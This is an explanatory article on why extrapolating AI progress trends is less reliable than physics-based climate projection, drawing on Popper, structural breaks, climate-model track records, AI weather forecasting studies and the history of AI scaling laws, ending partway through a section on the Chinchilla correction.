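# Fixed physical laws, changing AI methods and the limits of extrapolating trends

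## What is the difference between a physical law and a trend?

A physical law is a relation between quantities, such as the conservation of energy, that holds at any date and whatever people do. A trend is a regular change over time in a measured quantity, and it lasts only while the conditions that produce it persist. Climate scientists use models based on physical laws to project what will happen in the coming decades under certain conditions, such as a given path of greenhouse gas emissions. AI forecasters usually start from a trend, fit a line to the record and extrapolate, which means extending the line beyond the data. People disagree about how far this is safe when the methods behind the data keep changing.

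Most of the systems in AI forecasts are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number a trained model uses while answering. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Developers have changed how they combine these methods and inputs several times, most recently by adding reinforcement learning and more inference compute to large pretraining runs. Here, a change of method means a change in which inputs developers scale up or in how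 much capability those inputs produce.

### The argument from fixed laws

The case for trusting climate projections further than AI trend lines runs like this:

1. Climate projections use relations that do not change while the climate changes.
2. AI trend lines describe the results of methods, and the methods do change.
3. A pattern in past data is a safe guide to the future only while whatever produced the pattern stays in place.
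4. Therefore a long extrapolation is safer for the climate than for AI.

These premises are a reconstruction, because writers on AI often invoke climate science but no one in the debate appears to set out the whole chain. Much of the comparison concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) treated the IPCC as one possible model for a commission that would build scientific consensus on AI. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wanted a leading AI research conference to learn from how the IPCC selects its authors and expresses uncertainty. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked how the IPCC brings together many independently developed models, but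 worried that an AI version would face the same political pressure to downplay risks. None of these proposals depends on what the climate models contain.

Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, observed that AI forecasting has no established field of experts and no consensus like the one on climate change. He added that asking AI researchers when transformative AI will arrive is like asking oil or solar companies to forecast emissions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likens the forecasting of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to "early-stage climate projection", because researchers know little about what drives progress and seldom get the chance to check a forecast against the kind of event it predicts. This comparison implies that AI forecasting is less mature than climate projection and might catch up, given more modellers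 and a few decades of practice. The argument from fixed laws is more pessimistic, because practice will not help forecasters find a constant relation if none exists.

Denning (2025), in *Forecasting*, pointed out that anyone who predicts with a model assumes that the model will still be valid in the future period and that the analyst can project the values of its parameters. Denning's example is a mathematical model of jobs queueing at the servers of a computer network. Such models reliably calculate throughput to within 5% of the measured figure. But if engineers plan to install new servers and expect a different workload, they must estimate the new service times and visit counts, and errors in those estimates can be far larger than 5%. A well-tested model therefore produces a good forecast only if someone estimates the future conditions accurately.

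### Popper on laws and trends

The classic statement of this point is in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), by the philosopher of science Karl Popper. Popper argued against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course, and his main example was Marxism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, laws and trends differ first of all in logical form. A law is universal and covers every case of a kind, while a statement of a trend reports that something happened to rise or fall in a particular place over a particular period.

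Popper illustrates a law with a breaking thread, in a passage that Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes at length. The law is that every thread of a certain structure breaks under any weight above one pound. The initial conditions are that this thread has that structure and someone has hung two pounds on it. The break follows only from the law and the conditions together. If the weight is removed, the thread holds and the law is still true. A trend, unlike a law, depends on conditions that can change. Popper took Marx's claim that the means of production accumulate and remarked that one would hardly expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population.

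Popper accepted that trends exist and are useful. An explained trend, one whose conditions someone has identified, can persist for as long as those conditions do. The mistake is to treat it as unconditional, and the remedy is to try to imagine circumstances in which it would disappear. Rising benchmark scores, for example, might depend on growing budgets for training compute, a supply of chips and data, and a method that turns these into better answers. A change of method alters the last of these conditions. Jordan (1963) concluded in *Philosophy and Ideology* that even a forecaster who knows some of the conditions can never be certain of having found them all, and so cannot tell how long the trend will last.

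Recorded warming is itself a trend, and its continuation depends on emissions, among other things, so climate and AI do not divide neatly into law and trend. Popper held that natural science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can predict eclipses without an "if" only because the solar system is, in Popper's words, "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The climate is neither isolated from human decisions nor stationary, but physics provides a way to work out the consequences of conditions that have not yet occurred.

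Weather models illustrate the difference between relying on physical laws and extrapolating from past data. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* explains that physics-based models solve equations for processes in the atmosphere and ocean, while AI models learn statistical patterns from large amounts of historical data. The AI models do well when the weather resembles the past, but researchers found that they underestimate record-breaking events. heise's *Conventional weather models predict extreme events better than AI models* reports that the underestimate grows with the margin by which an event beats the old record. Sebastian Engelke of the University of Geneva attributed this to the difficulty neural networks have outside the range of their training data, whereas physical laws still hold in atmospheric states that nobody has observed.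 AI trend lines are in a worse position than these weather models, because record-breaking weather involves the same mechanism under new conditions, while a change in AI methods alters the mechanism itself.

Some philosophers think Popper claimed too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1980 reply by Hudelson, who argued that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible or unknowable. If Hudelson is right, there could be a law of technical progress. Anyone who thinks AI follows one would have to state it in a form that covers methods nobody has invented yet.

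### Can anyone forecast discovery?

Popper had a separate argument, which applies to AI more directly because new methods are discoveries. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes it from the 1957 preface. Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge. He concludes that no one can predict the future course of history, so no theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction, and historicism fails. The argument depends mainly on the claim that the growth of knowledge can't be predicted, and Popper's informal reason for it is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who in 2015 could have described exactly how to train a later AI system would already have made the discovery.

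Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the claim that we cannot have future knowledge now is true only by definition. Defining "future knowledge" as what people do not know now implies nothing about whether such knowledge will turn up or how much of it there will be. The article also mentions, but does not develop, a milder reply that people can foresee roughly what kind of thing is coming without knowing the details. At the start of the twentieth century, for example, people predicted television without understanding how to build a set.

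Both replies point to a distinction between what is discovered and how fast discoveries are made. Popper's argument is good against forecasts of what will be discovered but has little force against forecasts of the rate, since a person can expect a laboratory to find ten improvements next year without knowing what any of them will be. Popper limited the argument in a similar way. He said that it refutes prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences events, and that economists can still predict that certain developments will occur under certain conditions.

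This way around Popper's argument works in fewer cases than it seems to, though. A rate of discovery is itself a trend that depends on conditions such as the number of researchers, their budgets and how many easy ideas remain. The size of each discovery also matters. Suppose a field makes about 20 small discoveries a year, each of which improves some measure by 3.5%, so that together they roughly double it. If the discoveries arrive independently of one another, most years bring between 15 and 25 of them, and the measure grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. Now suppose the field instead makes one big discovery a year on average, and each one doubles the measure. More than a third of years then bring no gain at all, and about a quarter bring a fourfold gain or more. A forecaster who knew the average rate exactly could predict the yearly gain well in the first case but badly in the second. How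 big a discovery will be depends on its content, so Popper's argument still applies to forecasts of its size.

### Two ways to break a line

The simplest trend is a straight line, y = a + bt, where y is the measured quantity, t is the number of years since measurement began, a is the starting value and b is the gain per year. If five years of data fit a = 10 and b = 2 perfectly, the value in year 5 is 20 and the forecast for year 10 is 30.

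A structural break is a point in time after which the old parameters no longer describe the data. In a level shift, the series jumps once and then grows at its old rate. In a slope change, the growth rate changes permanently. The table compares the forecast with a level shift of 2 points in year 6 and with a slope change that doubles b from year 5 onward.

| Year | Forecast from the old line | Outcome after a level shift | Outcome after a slope change |
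|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 22 | 24 | 24 |
| 7 | 24 | 26 | 28 |
| 10 | 30 | 32 | 40 |
| 15 | 40 | 42 | 60 |

After the level shift, the forecast stays off by 2 points, and the series reaches each value one year earlier than forecast. After the slope change, the error grows every year, from 10 points in year 10 to 20 in year 15. The two outcomes are identical in year 6, so a forecaster cannot tell from the first result after a break which kind it was. With noisy data, the second and third results may not be enough either.

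Many AI charts use a logarithmic scale, on which a straight line means steady doubling. An error in extrapolating the line then matters much more. If each unit of y is one doubling, an error of 2 units is a factor of four, and an error of 20 units is a factor of about a million.

This ambiguity has arisen in AI forecasting. In 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, examined the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The forecasts drew on eleven data points from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI models can complete. This length had apparently begun growing faster in 2024 and 2025. If the faster pace was a lasting change of slope, AI would complete tasks of a month and a half with 80% reliability by mid-2027, but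 if the longer trend held, it would do so in 2031. METR had raised the possibility that a new kind of training had given a one-time boost, or level shift. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data, including one that levelled off before reaching that task length, and endorsed none of them. Fit alone could not show which curve was right, so a forecaster needed either a strong conceptual reason for the chosen curve or a record of successful tests.

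### Scaling laws and gravity

Scaling laws are the closest thing AI has to physical laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. It is usually a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion, which is about 11% if the exponent is 0.05. OpenAI researchers described such relations in 2020 and found some that held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

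In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to calling scaling laws "laws". He argued that they are observations, unlike universal laws such as gravity, and might stop holding, as Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, arguably did. Marcus (2025) repeated the passage in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* and noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had since said much the same. Marcus also objected that the formulas track how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them. In the 2025 article, he doubted that extra inference compute would be enough to rescue the approach. Later models have made that doubt outdated, but his point about laws does not depend on it.

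Marcus is right about the status of scaling laws, but that does not mean they forecast badly. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that they are valuable because they have held over so many orders of magnitude that researchers can use them to estimate how networks larger than any yet built will behave. It also concedes that prediction remains weak elsewhere in AI, partly because results depend heavily on settings that developers choose before training. Moore's law, Marcus's example, held for decades, and a forecaster who relied on it in most of those years would have done well. However, an observed regularity gives no indication of where it will stop.

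A scaling law also has an advantage over most AI trend lines because it is conditional. It gives the error to expect if a developer trains a certain kind of model with a certain amount of compute and data, much like the predictions Popper thought typical of natural science. A line of benchmark scores plotted against calendar years includes no such conditions. Its slope depends on spending, hardware, data and new methods, any of which can change without the others.

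## What does fixed physics guarantee in a climate projection?

In a climate projection, physics determines how strongly the temperature responds to emissions, but not how much people will emit. A projection with correct physics can therefore still predict the wrong temperature if it is based on a wrong guess about what people will burn.

### From carbon dioxide to degrees

A forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance caused by an outside factor such as carbon dioxide, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). Full climate models calculate the effects of a forcing by dividing the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and solving equations for energy, motion and water in every cell. A short calculation closely approximates their results for global average temperature.

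It starts with the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Each doubling adds about the same forcing, roughly 3.7 W/m², so the formula is

F = 3.7 × log₂(C / C₀)

where C is the present concentration and C₀ the concentration before industrialisation, about 278 parts per million (ppm). Forster and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put C at 425.6 ppm for 2025. The formula then gives about 2.3 W/m², close to the 2.37 W/m² from their more detailed method. Methane and other gases add to this. Aerosols, which are fine particles in the air, many of them from burning coal and oil, offset part of it by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. The total for all human influences is 3.10 W/m².

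The next step is to multiply the forcing by a response factor. Climate scientists usually express this factor as the transient climate response, which is the warming at the moment when a gradual rise has doubled the carbon dioxide concentration. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, uses a likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C. Dividing the midpoint, 1.8 °C, by 3.7 W/m² gives 0.49 °C of warming per W/m², and multiplying that by the forcing of 3.10 W/m² gives about 1.5 °C. Human-caused warming had reached about 1.37 °C by 2025, measured from the late nineteenth century.

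Turning this into a projection requires assuming a future carbon dioxide concentration. If it rises to 500 ppm and every other influence stays the same, the extra forcing is 0.86 W/m² and the extra warming is about 0.42 °C. If it stops at 450 ppm instead, the extra warming is about 0.14 °C. The response factor is the same in both cases, and the physics does not show which concentration people will choose.

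The formula also explains why warming has looked like a straight line for much of the past 50 years. As Lenssen notes, carbon dioxide has risen roughly exponentially, but temperature depends on the logarithm of its concentration, so temperature has risen roughly linearly. Under the same physics, temperature would stay nearly flat if emissions fell to zero.

### How did past projections turn out?

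Some projections are now old enough to check. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared the warming projected by models published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming observed after publication, up to 2017. The main count covers 17 projections and leaves out the one from 2007, because ten years of noisy data were too few to judge it. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

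Ten of the 17 passed, four projected too much warming and three projected too little. But eight used forcings that grew significantly faster or slower than the real ones. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing, which tests a model's physics separately from its assumptions about emissions. By this measure, 14 passed.

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by the NASA scientist James Hansen and his team, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. The scenario they considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcings grew 27% faster than the best estimate of the real ones, mainly because the team expected more methane and more halocarbons, which include many refrigerants. After adjusting for this difference, the projected warming per unit of forcing was about a fifth too high (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the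 uncertainty of the observations.

The rise from 10 to 14 is a net change, because five projections passed only after the correction and one, from 1970, passed only before it. Several models of the early 1970s responded too strongly because they ignored the time the ocean takes to absorb heat. They also left out every forcing except carbon dioxide, and the two errors partly cancelled, so their temperatures were about right. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change, the 17 projections averaged 0.69 both with and without the correction. Uncertainty about the real forcings also makes the corrected test easier to pass.

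Nobody can enter the actual forcings into a model until they have happened. For a government that wanted to know the temperature in advance, the relevant count is therefore 10 out of 17. The count of 14 out of 17 shows how good the forecast could have been with perfect knowledge of emissions.

The 1970s projections show that physics can predict a change that trend-fitting would miss. *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, 2026) describes a plateau in global temperature that began around 1940 and is usually explained by aerosols masking the effect of greenhouse gases. A forecaster in 1970 who extended the trend of the previous 25 years would have drawn a roughly flat line. Physical models projected warming before the data showed the change in slope, and the planet then warmed by about 0.2 °C per decade.

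### Physics against fitted patterns in weather forecasting

Weather forecasts can be checked within days, while climate projections take decades, so forecasts allow a much larger test of physical equations against patterns learned from data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test. Sebastian Engelke, whose explanation of the result appeared earlier, is a co-author.

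The physics-based model was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The three AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, all trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. For each land location outside Antarctica and each calendar month, the team found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017. They counted every 2020 value beyond these limits as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can account for many of the heat records, because it breaks records at neighbouring locations and on successive days.

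Across all the weather of 2020, all three AI models beat HRES on wind at nearly all forecast lengths, and all except Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most of them. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length, with the largest advantage in forecasts of a few days. The AI models also predicted too few records. They underestimated larger records by more, which Zhang and colleagues compared to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The team found the same pattern in 2018.

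A fitted pattern can fail outside its data because many different curves fit the same data about equally well, and the data cannot show which of them continues correctly. Suppose someone films a stone during the first second of its fall and fits a straight line to the distance it has covered. The best line is d = 4.9t − 0.8, with d in metres and t in seconds, and within that second it is never wrong by more than about 0.8 metres. After three seconds, the line predicts a fall of 14 metres, but the true distance is 44 metres. The law of gravity gives the right answer at both times (ignoring air resistance). A neural network is a far more flexible curve, but its training also rewards accuracy only on examples it has seen.

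### What learned weather models can do

This explanation is sound in principle, but later work has cast doubt on whether it accounts for the weather result. GraphCast and its competitors each produce a single forecast and are trained to minimize the average squared error, which a model does best by predicting the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 42 °C and an 80% chance of 36 °C. The mean is 37.2 °C, so if the old record is 40 °C, a model that has the odds exactly right will still not forecast a new one. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, which could reach 42 °C.

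Counting only the days when a record occurred also favours a model that predicts records too often, because its false alarms are not counted. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and ran other checks, including one on cases where the forecasts exceeded the old record, and HRES still performed better. A follow-up study, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reached a more mixed result. It compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, on the weather of 2022. The table gives its results for heat records.

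| Model | Share of heat records missed | Share of forecast heat records that did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% |

HRES missed the fewest records but raised the most false alarms. It scored best when false alarms were ignored, but on longer forecasts it did worse than all three AI models on a score that penalised false alarms more heavily than misses. Neither score is right for every user, since a hospital preparing for a heatwave may prefer a false alarm to a miss. Biegert and colleagues concluded that all four models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes and differed mainly in how readily they forecast them.

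A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. Depending on the forecast length, between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for the other, WeatherGen. After a standard statistical correction, ECMWF's ensemble did about as well as the AI ensembles on this measure, but the AI ensembles still did better on scores that also counted false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had expected AI ensembles to share the weakness of single-forecast AI models because they learn from the same data, but that expectation looks wrong, at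 least for heat records.

The results are less clear far beyond the old records. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on 2022 weather and found that their overall advantage on heat grew as the threshold moved further past the old record. But only 28 observed cases exceeded the most extreme heat threshold, and much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. In those cases, WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts were about 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Results for wind were mixed, and for temperature, changing the dataset used to represent the true weather could reverse the ranking.

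Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AI models now appear to outperform physics-based models on much ordinary weather and on the tracks of hurricanes and other tropical cyclones. Earlier AI models tended to underestimate how intense the strongest storms would become. The 2020 result is therefore good evidence about one type of AI model scored in one way, but it does not establish that a learned model must fail whenever a record is broken.

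A local weather record may not be new to an AI weather model, because these models train on data from the whole globe, and heat that is unprecedented in one country may resemble heat that occurs regularly in another. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had happened elsewhere. The models also depend on physics for their data. ERA5, which is used as training data, combines observations with a physical model. Most of the AI models also start each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that a physical model helped produce. By contrast, a trend line for AI progress rests on a single history with far fewer data points, so a forecaster cannot look up how the same change of method turned out somewhere else.

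### Constant laws, changing statistics

Fixed laws do not mean that the future will resemble the past. Engineers have long designed dams and drains on the assumption of stationarity, which *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) defines as the idea that natural systems fluctuate "within an unchanging envelope of variability". Under this assumption, river levels from the past 50 years are a fair sample of the next 50. Climate change undermines the assumption, and the paper argued that water planners should abandon it. The world was then spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of it built to last for decades.

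A small change in the average can greatly change how often extremes occur. Suppose a river's highest level each year follows a bell curve, and engineers build a wall that the river has a 1% chance of topping in any year. If the climate shifts the whole curve upwards by half a standard deviation, the chance rises to about 3.4%, and the "hundred-year flood" arrives about every 30 years. After a shift of one full standard deviation, it arrives about every 11 years. The physical laws stay the same throughout, but engineers who relied on the old river records would misjudge the flood risk. With a physical model, they could at least estimate how far the curve would move.

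### How well do scientists know the response?

The response factor may be fixed, but scientists know it only roughly. With the likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C per doubling, the forcing of 3.10 W/m² should have produced between 1.2 and 1.8 °C of warming. Climate models based on the same physical laws disagree so much that Lenssen discarded those whose response lay outside the likely range before comparing the rest with observations.

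Clouds are a major reason. Low clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, so a small change in their extent or brightness can substantially increase or reduce warming. The grid cells of a typical global climate model are around 100 kilometres wide. Most clouds are much smaller, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas and tune the settings until the model matches certain observations. Even a physics-based model is therefore partly fitted to data. Hausfather and colleagues point out that a simulation of past climate is not always independent of such tuning, so they tested the models only on the years after publication.

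How much the planet warms for a given forcing also depends on where the ocean warms. When the western tropical Pacific warms fastest, it heats the upper air across the tropics. Warm air above the cooler eastern Pacific then traps moisture near the surface, where it forms more low cloud that reflects sunlight. If the eastern Pacific catches up, some of this cloud disappears and the planet warms more for the same forcing. The western Pacific has warmed faster in recent decades, so a response factor estimated from those decades could be too low for a future in which the pattern changes. The simple calculation with a single response factor also works only while forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean stays at roughly the same temperature, as Hausfather and colleagues explain.

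Some parts of the climate may also have tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change reinforces itself and is hard to reverse. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. Past a certain point, much of the ice could be lost even if the temperature stopped rising. This process follows fixed physical laws, but a record from before the threshold may contain little sign of it, and multiplying a forcing by a constant factor will miss it. Models can simulate the process in principle, although scientists are unsure where the thresholds lie.

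Uncertainty about aerosols affects both the forcing and the estimate of the climate's response to it. Forster and colleagues put the aerosol forcing at −0.96 W/m², with a range from −1.58 to −0.40. This range is about twice as wide as the one for carbon dioxide, although the carbon dioxide forcing is more than twice as large. If aerosols cool strongly, they have offset more of the greenhouse gas forcing so far, and the climate must be more sensitive to have warmed as much as it has.

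In a rough calculation, the strongest aerosol cooling in the range reduces total forcing from 3.10 to 2.48 W/m², so the observed warming of 1.37 °C implies a response of about 2.0 °C per doubling of CO₂. With the weakest cooling, total forcing is 3.66 W/m² and the implied response is only 1.4 °C. The same temperature record therefore supports very different projections, depending on the strength of aerosol cooling, which nobody has measured well. Algorithmic gains cause a similar problem in AI, because an analyst who misjudges them will also misjudge how much of the progress came from compute.

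### Has warming sped up?

Recent temperatures have raised the question of whether the rate of warming has changed. Foster and Rahmstorf took five global temperature datasets and removed the estimated effects of volcanic eruptions, variations in the Sun and El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They then tested whether a straight line still described the data since 1970. They found with more than 98% confidence that it did not describe the adjusted data, but the evidence from the unadjusted data fell short of the usual 95% level.

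The estimated change in the warming rate depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the data. When Foster and Rahmstorf fitted two straight lines joined at a bend, the bend fell in 2013 or 2014, and the rate after it was 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade. A smooth curve with steady acceleration gave a current rate of 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade. Both fits are inconsistent with a constant rate, but at most one can be right about the current rate. Straight-line fits to successive ten-year periods agreed better with the two-line fit. In METR's data on AI, titotal found the same difficulty.

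Lenssen considered the methods generally sound but was more cautious about the result. No one can remove natural variability perfectly, and the statistical tests did not allow for errors in removing it. Lenssen also looked at climate model simulations of the same years. On average, the simulated warming rate rose from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C per decade in 2013–2025, but individual simulations varied so much that the two sets of results overlapped. The models therefore give reason to expect some acceleration, but it is hard to measure over such a short period.

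The amount of heat the planet is gaining provides separate evidence on whether warming is accelerating. The ocean absorbs about 90% of the excess heat, and the total heat gained fluctuates less than surface temperature. According to Forster and colleagues, the Earth gained heat at an average rate of 0.49 W/m² between 1971 and 2006 and 1.12 W/m² between 2013 and 2025. This increase makes it more likely that the acceleration is real, though it does not establish how fast the surface is now warming.

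Foster and Rahmstorf calculated that warming would pass 1.5 °C before 2030 if the recent rate continued. In a comment under Lenssen's article, Foster stressed that this was a conditional statement and that they had not tried to identify the cause of the faster warming. Their figure is therefore an extrapolation of a trend, even though it concerns the climate.

The leading explanation for the faster warming is cleaner air, which Foster and Rahmstorf describe as likely but not settled. In January 2020, new international rules sharply limited the sulphur in ships' fuel, and sulphur dioxide emissions from shipping fell from 10.4 million tonnes in 2019 to 2.0 million in 2020. Forster and colleagues estimate that falling sulphur emissions from all sources added about 0.1 W/m² of forcing between 2020 and 2025. If cleaner air is the main cause, physics limits how long the faster warming can last.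 Removing every human-made aerosol would add about 0.96 W/m², or roughly 0.5 °C at the response factor used above (range about 0.2 to 0.8 °C), and warming would slow again once little pollution was left to remove. If clouds are instead amplifying the warming more than expected, the faster rate could last for as long as greenhouse gases keep rising.

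## Which changes of method has AI gone through?

AI has gone through three main changes of method since about 2010: deep learning, the Transformer with ever larger pretraining runs, and reasoning models. In 2022, researchers also corrected the scaling law that developers had used to plan their training runs. Each change made a different input worth scaling up, which made some existing trend line less reliable for forecasting.

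| Change | Date | What became worth scaling | What became less informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | About 2010–2012 | Training compute and labelled data | The slow growth of training compute before 2010 |
| Transformer and large pretraining runs | 2017–2020 | Model size and amount of text | Error curves of older networks, past growth in model size |
| Corrected scaling law | 2022 | Data, in step with model size | Model size as a sign of capability |
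| Reasoning models | September 2024 | Reinforcement learning and inference compute | Pretraining compute and pretraining error |

### Deep learning

A neural network consists of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. Deep learning uses networks with many layers, in which later layers combine the patterns found by earlier ones. In older image-recognition systems, engineers usually designed such patterns by hand.

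The method became popular around 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after training on two graphics cards. Most of the ideas behind AlexNet were old, but it showed that more compute and more labelled images gave much better results, which made them worth paying for.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues traced the effect in a dataset of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly as fast as chips improved under Moore's law. From 2010 it doubled every 5.7 months. Over ten years, compute grows about 50-fold at the old rate and about two-million-fold at the new one, so a forecaster who extended the old trend from 2010 to 2020 would have underestimated compute by a factor of about 40,000.

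Sevilla and colleagues also described a third era, which began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go. Large companies started training models with 10 to 100 times the compute typical at the time. The compute used to train these models doubled about every 10 months.

The latest figure comes from *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. It reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reported growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010 for notable AI models of every kind, which are closer to what Sevilla and colleagues counted. The two figures cover different sets of models, so the gap between them is not evidence of a recent speed-up.

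### The Transformer and larger pretraining runs

Google researchers introduced the Transformer, a new design for neural networks, in 2017. The leading language networks before it, called LSTMs, processed a text one word at a time and kept a running summary. A Transformer can directly use any earlier word in the passage, and during training a chip can process all the words at once. This made it practical to train very large networks on very large amounts of text.

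The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also seems to grow with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both and found that error fell faster with added compute in Transformers. Their largest network had only 29 million parameters, so the size of the advantage in big models is an extrapolation. If the pattern holds, a curve fitted to LSTMs would have underestimated the performance of later language models, and by more as training runs grew.

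Pretraining needs no human labels, because the next token (a word or part of a word) in any text serves as the right answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its error, called the loss, is high when it gave the actual token a low probability. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s sought progress through new network designs and thought it simplistic to rely on scale alone. OpenAI then trained GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each with about 70 times as much compute as the one before.

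Model size also began to grow faster than its earlier trend. Sevilla and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the number of parameters doubled every 18 to 24 months across AI as a whole. In language models, the doubling time shortened to between 4 and 8 months sometime between 2016 and 2018.

### How researchers corrected the scaling law

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The compute needed is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, tried to find the best balance by training models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data to the power 0.27. With 100 times more compute,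 a developer should therefore make the model 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times more text.

Kaplan and colleagues suggested that their scaling relations might be like the ideal gas law, which links the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whatever molecules it is made of. Developers largely followed their advice to increase model size faster than training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Less than two years later, MT-NLG had three times as many parameters but trained on slightly less text.

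In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and reached a different answer. They estimated the exponent relating the best model size to compute in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Model size and training data should therefore grow about equally, so a developer with 100 times more compute should increase each about tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion but trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

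The formula they fitted shows why the smaller model did better:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, quote corrected constants from Epoch AI (A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085, β = 0.366). With these, Gopher's limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.13. For Chinchilla, each adds about 0.08, so the sum of the two terms falls from 0.18 to 0.16 with no increase in compute.

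### Why small experiments hid the error

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the mistake on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually reduce it gradually over a run, and the 2020 study had used the same schedule for runs of every length. Two later studies tested this explanation and found that it accounted for little of the discrepancy.

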